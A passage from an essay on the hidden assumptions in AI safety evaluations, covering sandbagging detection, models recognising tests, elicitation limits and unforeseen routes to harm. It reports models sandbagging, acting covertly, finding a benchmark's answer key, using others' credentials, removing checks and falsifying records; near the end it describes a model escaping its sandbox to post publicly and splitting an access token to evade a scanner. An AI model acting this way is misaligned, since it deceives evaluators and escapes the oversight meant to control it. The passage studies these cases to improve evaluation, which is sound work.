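Other studies report very different recovery rates. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) claimed that adding random noise to a model's parameters reliably distinguishes sandbagging models from others, because the noise can improve a sandbagging model's score. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results when they tried a related technique after their contest. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), noise recovered very little of the hidden capability.

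In the 2026 study, how well a method recovered the ability also depended on how researchers had suppressed it. The study tested two versions of one model that fail for different reasons. Showing the first version five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 58% accuracy, while two forms of further training reached only 28% and 39%. With the second version, the five examples reached 27% and training reached 55% and 58%. An evaluator who used only the five examples would have badly underestimated the second version, and one who used only further training would have underestimated the first. Writing the start of the model's answer for it worked about equally well on both, at 57% and 61%.

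*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity while it answers. The method recovered 90% to 101% of the hidden ability across eleven locked models. A figure above 100% means the model did better than it did with its password. On models released by another research team, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the ability in two cases but only 44% in a third.

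Psychologists can detect a faked inability without getting the person to demonstrate the ability. On a test with two options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about half right by guessing. With 50 questions, the chance of getting 15 or fewer right is about 0.3%, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models did not systematically avoid the right answers, so the method did not detect their underperformance. The method could not help with the forty tasks either, because a model guessing at random would almost never break into a network. Its expected score would be close to zero, which leaves no room for a score clearly below chance.

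### From planted cases to ordinary models

The contest shows that a model can hide an ability from skilled people who are looking for it. It provides no evidence of how common this is, because the researchers chose to lock two of the five models. The recovery results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that worked on only 22% of locked models would still have a 5% chance of working on both.

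To apply the results to an ordinary model, evaluators also have to assume that the same methods would recover an ability it was hiding. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that came to sandbag for its own goals. Such a model might adapt to resist training. But it might also reason about its plan in writing, where people could read it, whereas locked models need no plan. So it isn't clear whether locked models are too easy or too hard a test. Recovery can vary widely even among models that researchers locked in broadly similar ways, as the drop to 44% on one model shows.

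Developers look for sandbagging in models that nobody trained to hide anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that monitoring Claude Opus 5 in internal use had found no instances. The same monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions or access services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, so it can detect some rare misbehaviour. Finding no sandbagging is more reassuring the more often the monitoring would detect it. Anthropic could estimate how often by mixing in work from models it had trained to hold back, though it would again have to assume that those models were similar enough to Opus 5.

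### When 160 teams fail

People can also conclude too early that something is impossible even when nobody is hiding anything. All 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted life outcomes poorly. Inferring from this that such outcomes are unpredictable is like inferring that a model lacks an ability because it failed at a task.

The challenge provides good evidence that the methods were not the main problem. Teams working independently tried many methods, and simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones. If the data had contained strong patterns that simple models could not capture, the complex models should have done better, although the small number of families made this harder.

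But all 160 teams used the same survey, so their shared failure could not show whether the survey had left out something important. Likewise, if 160 elicitation methods all failed with a harness that erased the model's memory, their agreement could not show whether the harness caused the failure. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore distinguish two reasons why even the best possible predictor might do badly. The outcome may be largely random, or the data may lack the facts needed to predict it. Studies using other data have predicted some outcomes much better, including which students will drop out.

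The most useful evidence came from looking at individual failures. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the researchers who interviewed 40 of the families traced some errors to relevant facts that the survey had recorded wrongly, too coarsely or not at all. A better survey could have corrected those errors, but not the ones caused by events that took place after it. OpenAI's staff similarly learned that Sol was failing partly because it had no access to its earlier reasoning. If a model has the information, tools and time it needs and still goes wrong, its failure is better evidence that the ability is missing.

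### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can be more confident that a failure shows a missing ability if they try stronger methods and the score doesn't improve. The methods have to differ in kind, as Astra's results show. In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high added 16 points, the next step added less than 5, and the step to maximum added about 3. Someone who varied only the effort might have concluded that Astra was close to its limit at 62.7%. Changing the harness raised the score to nearly 100%.

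They can also test their methods on hidden abilities of known size, as in the calibration study described earlier. Such a study would be more informative if it used several models and the testers did not know how their colleagues had hidden the ability. If the testers recovered only 44% of the ability from one model, they would know how far their methods might fall short.

No amount of such evidence can show that every possible method would fail, but evaluators don't always need to show that. If the danger is that people will misuse a model, evaluators only need to get more out of it than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to do this by testing a version without safety training and training it further for the dangerous task, while the public could only send prompts through a service that the developer monitors.

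Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it. Attackers could then train it too, and could use elicitation methods invented long after the evaluation. It is also hard to know how much a government could achieve, since much of the evidence is secret. But even a well-funded attacker has reason to give up on the model if another route to the same goal is cheaper. Barnett and Thiergart think this limits misuse as long as models neither exceed human abilities nor make attacks much cheaper to carry out at scale. They also think the evaluations done in 2024 were very likely to miss dangerous abilities.

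Evaluators have no such standard when the danger is that a model will act on its own. They can't stop once they have drawn out more of the model's abilities than the best human attacker would, because the model might use those abilities better than any person could. It might also find a route to harm that requires none of the skills in the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation in this case.

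Evaluators can learn somewhat more about a model's ability by letting it plan its own attempts and build its own tools, as Astra did in PRO-LONG. A success would show what the model can do without human guidance, but a failure would show little unless the evaluators had separate evidence that the model was trying.

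## Assuming that behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

Training a model further cannot show what it would have done without that training. People who want to know how a model tends to behave therefore have to watch it in a test and assume that it will behave much the same way in use.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this assumption an exact form. They take one behaviour at a time, such as deceiving the user, and compare the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use. If P(test) and P(use) are how often the model shows the behaviour in each setting, the Evaluation Differential is the gap between them:

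ED = P(test) − P(use)

Someone who treats a test result as a forecast assumes that ED is close to zero. Each behaviour needs its own assumption, since a model could refuse harmful requests equally often in both settings but lie less when tested. The assumption is also separate from the one about sampling. A developer could draw its test tasks at random from real requests, and ED could still be large if something about the test let the model distinguish it from real use.

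An overall average cannot reveal the gap, however many runs it includes. Suppose an evaluator runs half the cases in a test-like setting and half in a use-like one. One model deceives the user in every test-like case and no others, while another deceives the user half the time in both settings. Both models deceive the user in 50% of cases overall, but the first has an ED of 1 and the second has an ED of 0.

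### Recognition, effect and direction

People often run together three claims: that models recognise tests, that recognition changes what they do, and that the change makes them look safer than they are. A simplified model shows how the claims are related. Let r(test) be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and r(use) the share of cases in use that it takes for tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it thinks somebody is testing it and at rate m₀ when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

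ED = (r(test) − r(use)) × (m₁ − m₀)

If a model can recognise tests, it suspects a test more often during testing than in use, so the first bracket is positive. If that suspicion changes how often it misbehaves, the second bracket is not zero. The model looks safer in testing than it is in use only if it misbehaves less when suspicious, so that m₁ is lower than m₀. As an invented example, suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of cases in use, and misbehaves 2% of the time when it is suspicious and 12% when it is not. It would then misbehave in 4% of test cases and 11% of cases in use.

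If either bracket is zero, there is no gap. A model can therefore be highly suspicious of tests without causing a gap, provided that it is equally suspicious in use or that suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour.

### Whether models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project of LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

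The answers depend on the question. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 hardly ever said that a task was meant to measure its performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said a test. Questions that worked well for one model could also work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model separately.

They also found a flaw in earlier studies, which had mixed real conversations from different companies' models. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. A study that compares tests of one model with real conversations of another may therefore partly measure how well the judge recognises a writing style.

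Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, and the researchers acknowledge that neither they nor anyone before them has tested that assumption. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

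Smaller models are worse at recognising tests, and some seem to be detecting a prompt's format instead of its purpose. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models whose parameters anyone can download. On an earlier set of transcripts, 24 of them beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Nayan and colleagues then used prompts in which the format, benchmark or casual, varied independently of the purpose. One of Google's Gemma models dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and one of Meta's Llama models from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both had been treating anything laid out like a benchmark question as a test.

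Format may also have raised Li and colleagues' figures, since their test transcripts contain more short questions and their real ones more coding sessions. But a test result can mislead even if the model doesn't understand that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark question, and only the tests look like that, its behaviour under test will differ from its behaviour in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point when they say their argument doesn't depend on models being aware in any philosophical sense.

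A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers read models' written reasoning to see how often they do. OpenAI's March 2026 study with Apollo Research, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced how this reasoning developed in o3. During a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests the share stayed at zero. The study also tracked a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

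The changes after this stage are harder to interpret. In one environment, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

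Evidence from models' internal representations suggests that they sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined these representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. They compare this with the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model voiced suspicion in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These percentages come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show how often recognition goes unspoken. To measure that, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same transcripts.

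### Whether recognition changes what models do

Recognising the test affected at least one capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering difficult research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

For behaviour such as deception, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested and leave the task alone. Comparing attempts in which the model mentioned a test with attempts in which it did not is not enough, because the situations may have differed in other ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research came close to this in the experiments behind OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They had trained two models to reason about written rules against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding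 or distorting task-relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but the trained models also speculated more openly that they were in a test.

According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the researchers then edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added them. In these tests, m₁ was therefore lower than m₀, and some of the improvement from training may have come from greater awareness of tests. The direction of the effect doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this. An edit also leaves the model with reasoning it did not write, so researchers need to know what effect unrelated edits of the same length would have.

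Nayan and colleagues instead varied the prompt, giving 35 models harmful requests with and without an added sentence about the circumstances. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since compliance fell whether the added sentence announced a test or ruled one out, these sentences may work mainly by drawing attention to consequences. Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on a few models and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one of them. Most of the effects on individual models were too small to distinguish from chance.

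These results show that framing matters, but they don't measure the effect of a model recognising a test, since it may not believe what a prompt tells it. Nayan and colleagues also could not find a single underlying trait of evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 correlations they calculated between their measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation was significant. A developer who reports that a model detects few tests has therefore shown little about how much its behaviour would change if it detected one.

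Awareness can also depend on what the model stands to lose. In one version of an OpenAI environment, the instructions tell the model that it is in an evaluation and that a high score will prevent its deployment. In a second version, they say that a low score will prevent it. During o3's capabilities training, reasoning about the evaluation became more common in the first version, which rewards deliberate failure, but not in the second. An evaluator who measured awareness only where the model had nothing to gain from it would have missed the increase.

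### Six models and their warnings

The most direct evidence on whether models behave better in tests than in use comes from a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. According to the news site Infobae, they tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test and so look safer than they are.

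The models mentioned that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. So they did distinguish the two fairly well, though with a good many false alarms. (In its March study OpenAI had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of Codex conversations, but it was sampling ordinary traffic, whereas Hsu and Arnesen chose real cases for their resemblance to the test.)

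The models succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, but their success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The lower rate is understandable, because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

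Wrong guesses about a test's purpose probably don't explain the whole gap. If every guess had been right, and all attempts had succeeded as often as those with right guesses did, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points. That would cover the smallest of the six gaps but less than half of the largest. This estimate also assumes that the guess caused the result. Some warnings may be ambiguous, which could make a model more likely both to misread the test and to fail for other reasons.

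Another possible explanation is that the test cases are harder. OpenAI builds fixed tests around failures it already knows about, in environments designed to bring them out. A case built to provoke a failure will tend to be harder than a real case that resembles it, even for a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their matching is approximate and that six models are a small sample. To separate difficulty from awareness, researchers could remove the artificial features of the test cases one at a time, leaving the warnings unchanged, and see whether the gap closes.

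OpenAI adds that models which did better on the test also tended to do better in production. Similarly, in the repeat of ImageNet, the new images lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed their ranking. A company could use such a test to choose the more careful of two models, but the test would give a poor estimate of how often either one ignores warnings in use.

The study also shows why m₁ has no single value. A model that recognises a test will act on its guess about what the testers want, and different guesses lead to different behaviour. In the 2025 experiments, thinking about tests made covert actions rarer, while in Hsu and Arnesen's study it was associated with worse behaviour. Evaluators therefore need evidence about a particular test before they can treat misbehaviour under it as a lower or upper bound on misbehaviour in use.

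### Asking a model what it would do

Hsu and Arnesen compared models' behaviour in the test with their behaviour in use, but many safety tests consist only of questions about what a model would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and offer a choice of answers. In one of its examples, the model is told that it is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

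They argue that predicting a model's behaviour from such answers relies on two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the model's answers carry over to what it does as an agent, when software (a scaffold, or harness) connects it to tools and carries out its decisions. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behaviour carries over from some real situations to the others that matter. Evaluation awareness threatens situation-generalization, and so do ordinary differences between situations.

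Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on scaffold-generalization. They describe a question in which a model learns that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it has access to the company's files, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In their illustration, an agent that was really in that position would instead receive messages about lunch, a cheerful email about a software update due tomorrow, a fire safety policy and a folder of instructions for installing models. Nobody would tell it that the update will replace it or that it could make a copy, and nobody would ask it to choose.

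The agent also has more options, since it can do anything its tools allow, while the questionnaire offers two or three answers. It acts over many steps and sees the results, and the surrounding software partly determines how it reasons and plans. The questionnaire also relies on the model being able and willing to predict its own behaviour accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the answers are unlikely to represent what agents do, although they call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

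Their argument gives good reasons to doubt scaffold-generalization but doesn't show that it is false. A questionnaire need not resemble the behaviour it predicts. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion if people who score high on it act in a more extraverted way, even though filling in a form is unlike going to a party. Researchers could check safety questionnaires this way by asking many models what they would do, putting each model in an agent environment where it faces that choice, and seeing whether the answers predict the actions. Few questionnaire designers could object to this test, since most claim to measure something very broad.

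But the agent environment would be a test too. Agreement between the questionnaire and the environment would support scaffold-generalization without showing whether the model behaves that way in use.

### What a known gap does to a claim

Some claims survive a difference between test and use better than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort them as follows:

| Claim | Example | If the model behaves differently in use |
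|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The model deceived a user in this test" | Still true of the test, but no guide to how often it happens in use |
| Frequency | "It deceives users in 5% of cases" | Weaker, though the 5% is still an upper or lower bound if evaluators know the direction of the gap |
| Threshold | "It deceives users in fewer than 10% of cases" | Possibly false, even though the test result met the threshold |
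| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | "It would not help to disable its own monitoring" | Undetermined |

In their example of a threshold claim, a developer wants to show that a model schemes in less than 10% of cases in use, and the model schemes in 5% of test cases. If other evidence suggests that the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 25%, and the seemingly reassuring result supports the conclusion that the model exceeds the threshold.

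The gap between a model's behaviour under test and its behaviour in use may be impossible to estimate for two reasons. An outside auditor may not have enough access to the model, a problem the developer could fix. Or the task may exist only as a test, so there is no ordinary use to compare it with. For example, no developer has, or wants to collect, records of how its models behave when they have a real chance to seize control of the company's computers.

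### A regress

If no record of use exists, evaluators have to stage the situation, and this seems to lead to a regress:

1. To check whether test behaviour matches behaviour in use, evaluators need examples of behaviour that the model does not take for a test.
2. Where use has supplied none, they have to stage the situation so well that the model believes it is real.
3. To show that the model believed it, they have to find out what it was thinking, by asking it, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.
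4. A model that saw through the staged situation might also see through this second inquiry and conceal its suspicion. The result is therefore good evidence only if the model behaves in the inquiry as it would if nobody were checking.
5. That is the assumption they set out to check, applied to a new test.

The argument is right about some behaviour, but its first step requires more than evaluators need. They want to know how the model behaves in use, whatever it believes there. Hsu and Arnesen found that models suspected a test in up to 23.5% of the real Codex cases they examined, and those cases still count as use. A developer with good records of use can compare them directly with test results, which avoids the regress. The developer has to assume that it can tell from the records whether the model behaved well, but people can check that by reading a sample.

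Records of this kind exist for conduct that is common and usually harmless, such as ignoring a warning or misreporting whether a job is finished. They are much less useful for rare and serious conduct, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of opportunities the model had, not the number of conversations. Suppose a developer has records of ten million conversations, and the model did not copy itself to an outside computer in any of them. If it had a real chance to do so in only 20 of them, and these were independent, the 95% upper bound on how often it takes such a chance is about 14%. If it never had the chance, the records place no limit on the rate.

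Even if a model passed up 20 chances to escape, it might still take a better one. A model that wanted to escape and could judge its prospects would ignore chances that were likely to fail, so its restraint in those 20 cases would be poor evidence of how it would act when escape was likely to succeed.

A new model also starts with no record of use, though developers can get a limited one by using the model internally first. Otherwise they have to assume that the gap between test and use will be about as large as it was for earlier models. Earlier models would be a rough guide, since Hsu and Arnesen's six gaps ranged from about 10 to 37 points on a single test.

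### Making tests look like use

One reply to the regress is to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work, for example by taking real conversations, removing the last reply and letting the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that such a conversation still bears the marks of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove these marks, which continued to affect how test-like the conversation seemed. OpenAI has found other clues in such simulations, such as a simulated tool returning a result that conflicts with an earlier one. It also warns that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, so testers have to check realism again for each new model.

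Testers may drop the attempts in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. In one audit, Anthropic took its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, though it considered this far from enough. This selection does no harm when the aim is to show that a model can misbehave without voicing suspicion. But an estimate of how often the model misbehaves would then treat the dropped attempts as missing at random. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the remaining attempts without saying so.

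No matter how realistic a test is, a model may suspect it is being tested when it has an opportunity to do serious harm, because such opportunities are so rare in real use. If developers staged a particular opportunity 999 times for every time it arose in use, a model with this information would put the probability of being in a test at 99.9% each time, even if the staged versions were perfect copies.

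The model's suspicion is a limited problem because it would be equally suspicious when the real opportunity came. In the formula for ED, r(test) and r(use) would both be 0.999, and the gap would be zero. Testers therefore need to make sure only that the model can't tell a test from real use, which is a weaker requirement than making it believe the test is real, and a better target for measurement. This is still hard to do, because copies of real situations are never perfect, and a model that intended to misbehave could wait for some sign that no tester could fake. Testers also can't compare a staged opportunity with a real one if no real one has ever occurred.

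### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can also try to alter the model's belief that it is being tested, rather than make the test more convincing. The 2025 edits to written reasoning were an early version of this, but they would miss any suspicion that didn't appear in that reasoning. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the pattern that distinguishes tests from use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

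Nayan and colleagues tried this mainly on two small Gemma models. Some rewordings of the prompts pushed the models' own answers below chance, but the researchers could still read the distinction between test and use from the models' internal activity, with a score above 0.98. A model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the information it has. When the researchers altered this pattern of activity, the models' results on three other tasks changed, while random alterations did not have this effect.

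This method answers part of the regress because it does not rely on the model to report its beliefs honestly, but researchers still have to find the right pattern. The pattern they weaken might represent formality of language or the presence of a question mark, so weakening it could change behaviour for a reason unrelated to tests.

Participants in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, disagree about whether the method can settle the matter for the best models. One side thinks a controlled experiment could. The other side objects that interfering with a leading model in this way always makes it less capable, so the experiment would show how a somewhat weaker model behaves. One suggested answer is that misbehaviour changes gradually with capability, so researchers could use interventions that do only slight damage and allow for it. That assumption is plausible for many behaviours but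 least safe for scheming, because a model may not attempt to scheme until it is capable enough to expect success, and a slight loss of ability could take it below that point.

Researchers could use production records to test the interventions themselves. They could apply one to a model in the test about warnings and see whether the model's success rate moves to the rate in real Codex sessions. If this happened for several models and several kinds of common conduct, they would have reason to believe that the intervention produces the behaviour seen in use. They could then apply it to staged opportunities for serious harm. They would have to assume that it works as well there, much as physicists who had checked their thermometers at moderate temperatures had to assume that they remained reliable at higher ones. But this assumption is narrower than the original one, and tests on further kinds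 of common conduct could show it to be false.

### Combining lines of evidence

Each method has its own weakness, so a developer might combine several. OpenAI uses fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. Such a search is good at showing what a model may do, but it cannot show how often the model does it in use, because the agents choose the situations and keep trying until something goes wrong.

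Combining methods adds less evidence if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three methods gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model behaves the same way in use and 16% of the time if it does not. One reassuring result multiplies the odds that behaviour matches by five. If the methods are independent, three such results multiply them by 125. Now suppose that, among models that behave differently in use, there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise all three methods and produce falsely reassuring results on them. The multiplier for three reassuring results falls from 125 to about five, the same as for one result alone. Adding a fourth method open to the same deception would not raise it.

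The 10% is invented, but developers could investigate the real figure. They could train some models to behave well whenever they detect a test and badly otherwise, then give these and some ordinary models to testers who did not know which were which. If every method passed the same altered models, the methods would share a weakness, and the developer could not treat their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence. If the examination of internal activity caught altered models that the other two methods missed, its results would deserve more weight. As with the password-locked models, the developer would still have to assume that a model that developed this behaviour without being deliberately trained to would be no harder to catch.

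## What a safety decision still has to assume

Suppose the developer in the forty-task example has dealt with every assumption so far. Its scorer works, its tasks are a fair sample, its elicitation was strong, and the model behaves in use as it did in the test. The developer can then conclude that the model lacks the skill the tasks measure. To call the model safe to release, the developer also has to assume that it tested the right skills and that the model has no other route to serious harm.

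### What sound tests leave open

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind safety claims about existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. As with elicitation, their verdicts on these assumptions often depend on whether the danger is people misusing a model or the model acting on its own, because evaluators have a human standard to match only for misuse.

| Assumption | If the danger is misuse | If the danger is a model acting on its own |
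|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm that an existing model offers | Perhaps justifiable, though hard if the attackers include governments | Perhaps much harder to justify |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators understand the routes as well as attackers do | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
| Evaluators brought out the model's abilities | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have better access than attackers | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
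| Evaluators have considered every route that the next models will offer | Perhaps justifiable one day, but not yet | Not feasible |

Evaluators use proxy tasks in place of activities that are too dangerous to test directly. They can infer safety from failure at a proxy only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real activity. Otherwise, a model that fails the proxy may still be able to do the real activity another way.

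Forecasts require further assumptions. Some models may be too dangerous even to create, so developers look for precursor abilities, simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They plan to stop when they find them. This assumes that a model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they know of no good method for establishing such an order in general. If both abilities depend on a third factor, they could appear together.

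The gap between the two abilities also has to be long enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose a developer tests its models each time training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) has grown by a factor s, and the dangerous ability appears at g times the compute at which the precursor appeared. If g is at least s, there will always be a test in between. If g is smaller, and the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, then

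chance of a warning = log g / log s

With a test at every fourfold increase and a twofold gap, the developer gets a warning half the time. Testing at every doubling would be enough, but the developer has to know the gap, g, to know that. It could measure g for harmless pairs of abilities in past models, but would then have to assume that dangerous pairs are similar. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, better algorithms can also produce a dangerous ability without more compute, so a developer that schedules tests by compute alone could miss it.

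They think evaluators could feasibly track everything that makes models more capable, especially if developers have to report it honestly. Trusting the forecasts would require a track record, which nobody had when they wrote in 2024. There may also be few generations of models to build one on before models become dangerous.

### Routes nobody has thought of

A developer might list the routes to harm, rule out each one and conclude that the model is safe. This is reasoning by elimination, and it works only if the list is complete. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists choose fundamental theories in much the same way and have a poor record of completing the list. They repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported about equally well another theory that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's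 scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that cells throughout the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence would also have fitted that idea.

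Some critics reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants have also made scientists more cautious about departing from accepted theories.

He accepts some reasoning by elimination. A mechanic who rules out the battery, the fuel and the starter motor has good reason to think that few other faults remain, because mechanics have seen many cars that would not start. Evaluators who list the ways criminals might misuse a model are in a somewhat similar position because they can draw on long experience of crime, but they have no comparable experience of highly capable models acting on their own. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model's training may be very unlike a human education. A language model also trained on genetic data, for instance, might spot biological dangers that people miss.

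The claim that a list of dangers is complete is refutable but not confirmable, since one new kind of incident would disprove it. A developer can still estimate how incomplete its list is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. If someone has sorted N incidents into kinds, and n₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

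If a developer has recorded 60 unwanted actions by its model, and 12 kinds of action occurred only once, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 20%. This estimate assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which becomes doubtful when the developer introduces a more capable model or gives it longer tasks. The 20% also covers any new kind of action, whether trivial or catastrophic.

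### Failures that OpenAI's tests had missed

OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes surprises of this kind. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and the model did things that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but the contest's rules tell entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the outside network and then making the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

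In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the computer that scored them. A scanner stopped it after detecting an access token, which works like a password for software. The model then split the token into two pieces that its program rejoined when it ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI's controls examined one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

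A test that works for models that stop at the first obstacle may be inadequate for a model that keeps trying. OpenAI discovered this by monitoring the model in use. It could not have done so by checking the scoring of its existing tests or adding more tasks of the same length.

OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment, but it timed out before it could run.

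The replay is weak evidence about other dangers because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing these failures. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention are better evidence because they included new situations, but they cover only what the monitor could detect and the opportunities that arose in that time.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. This approach is sensible where people can notice the harm and undo it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it may not be enough for a powerful model with harmful aims, because training such a model and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control. The GitHub submission is a harmless example of how hard it can be to undo something. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen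 the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries cite it.

### Testing a proxy in the laboratory

Developers often use tests of biological knowledge as a proxy for how much a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. The best models outperform experts on some of these tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such models help novices in a laboratory.

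Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and the researchers taught them only safety and how to use language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

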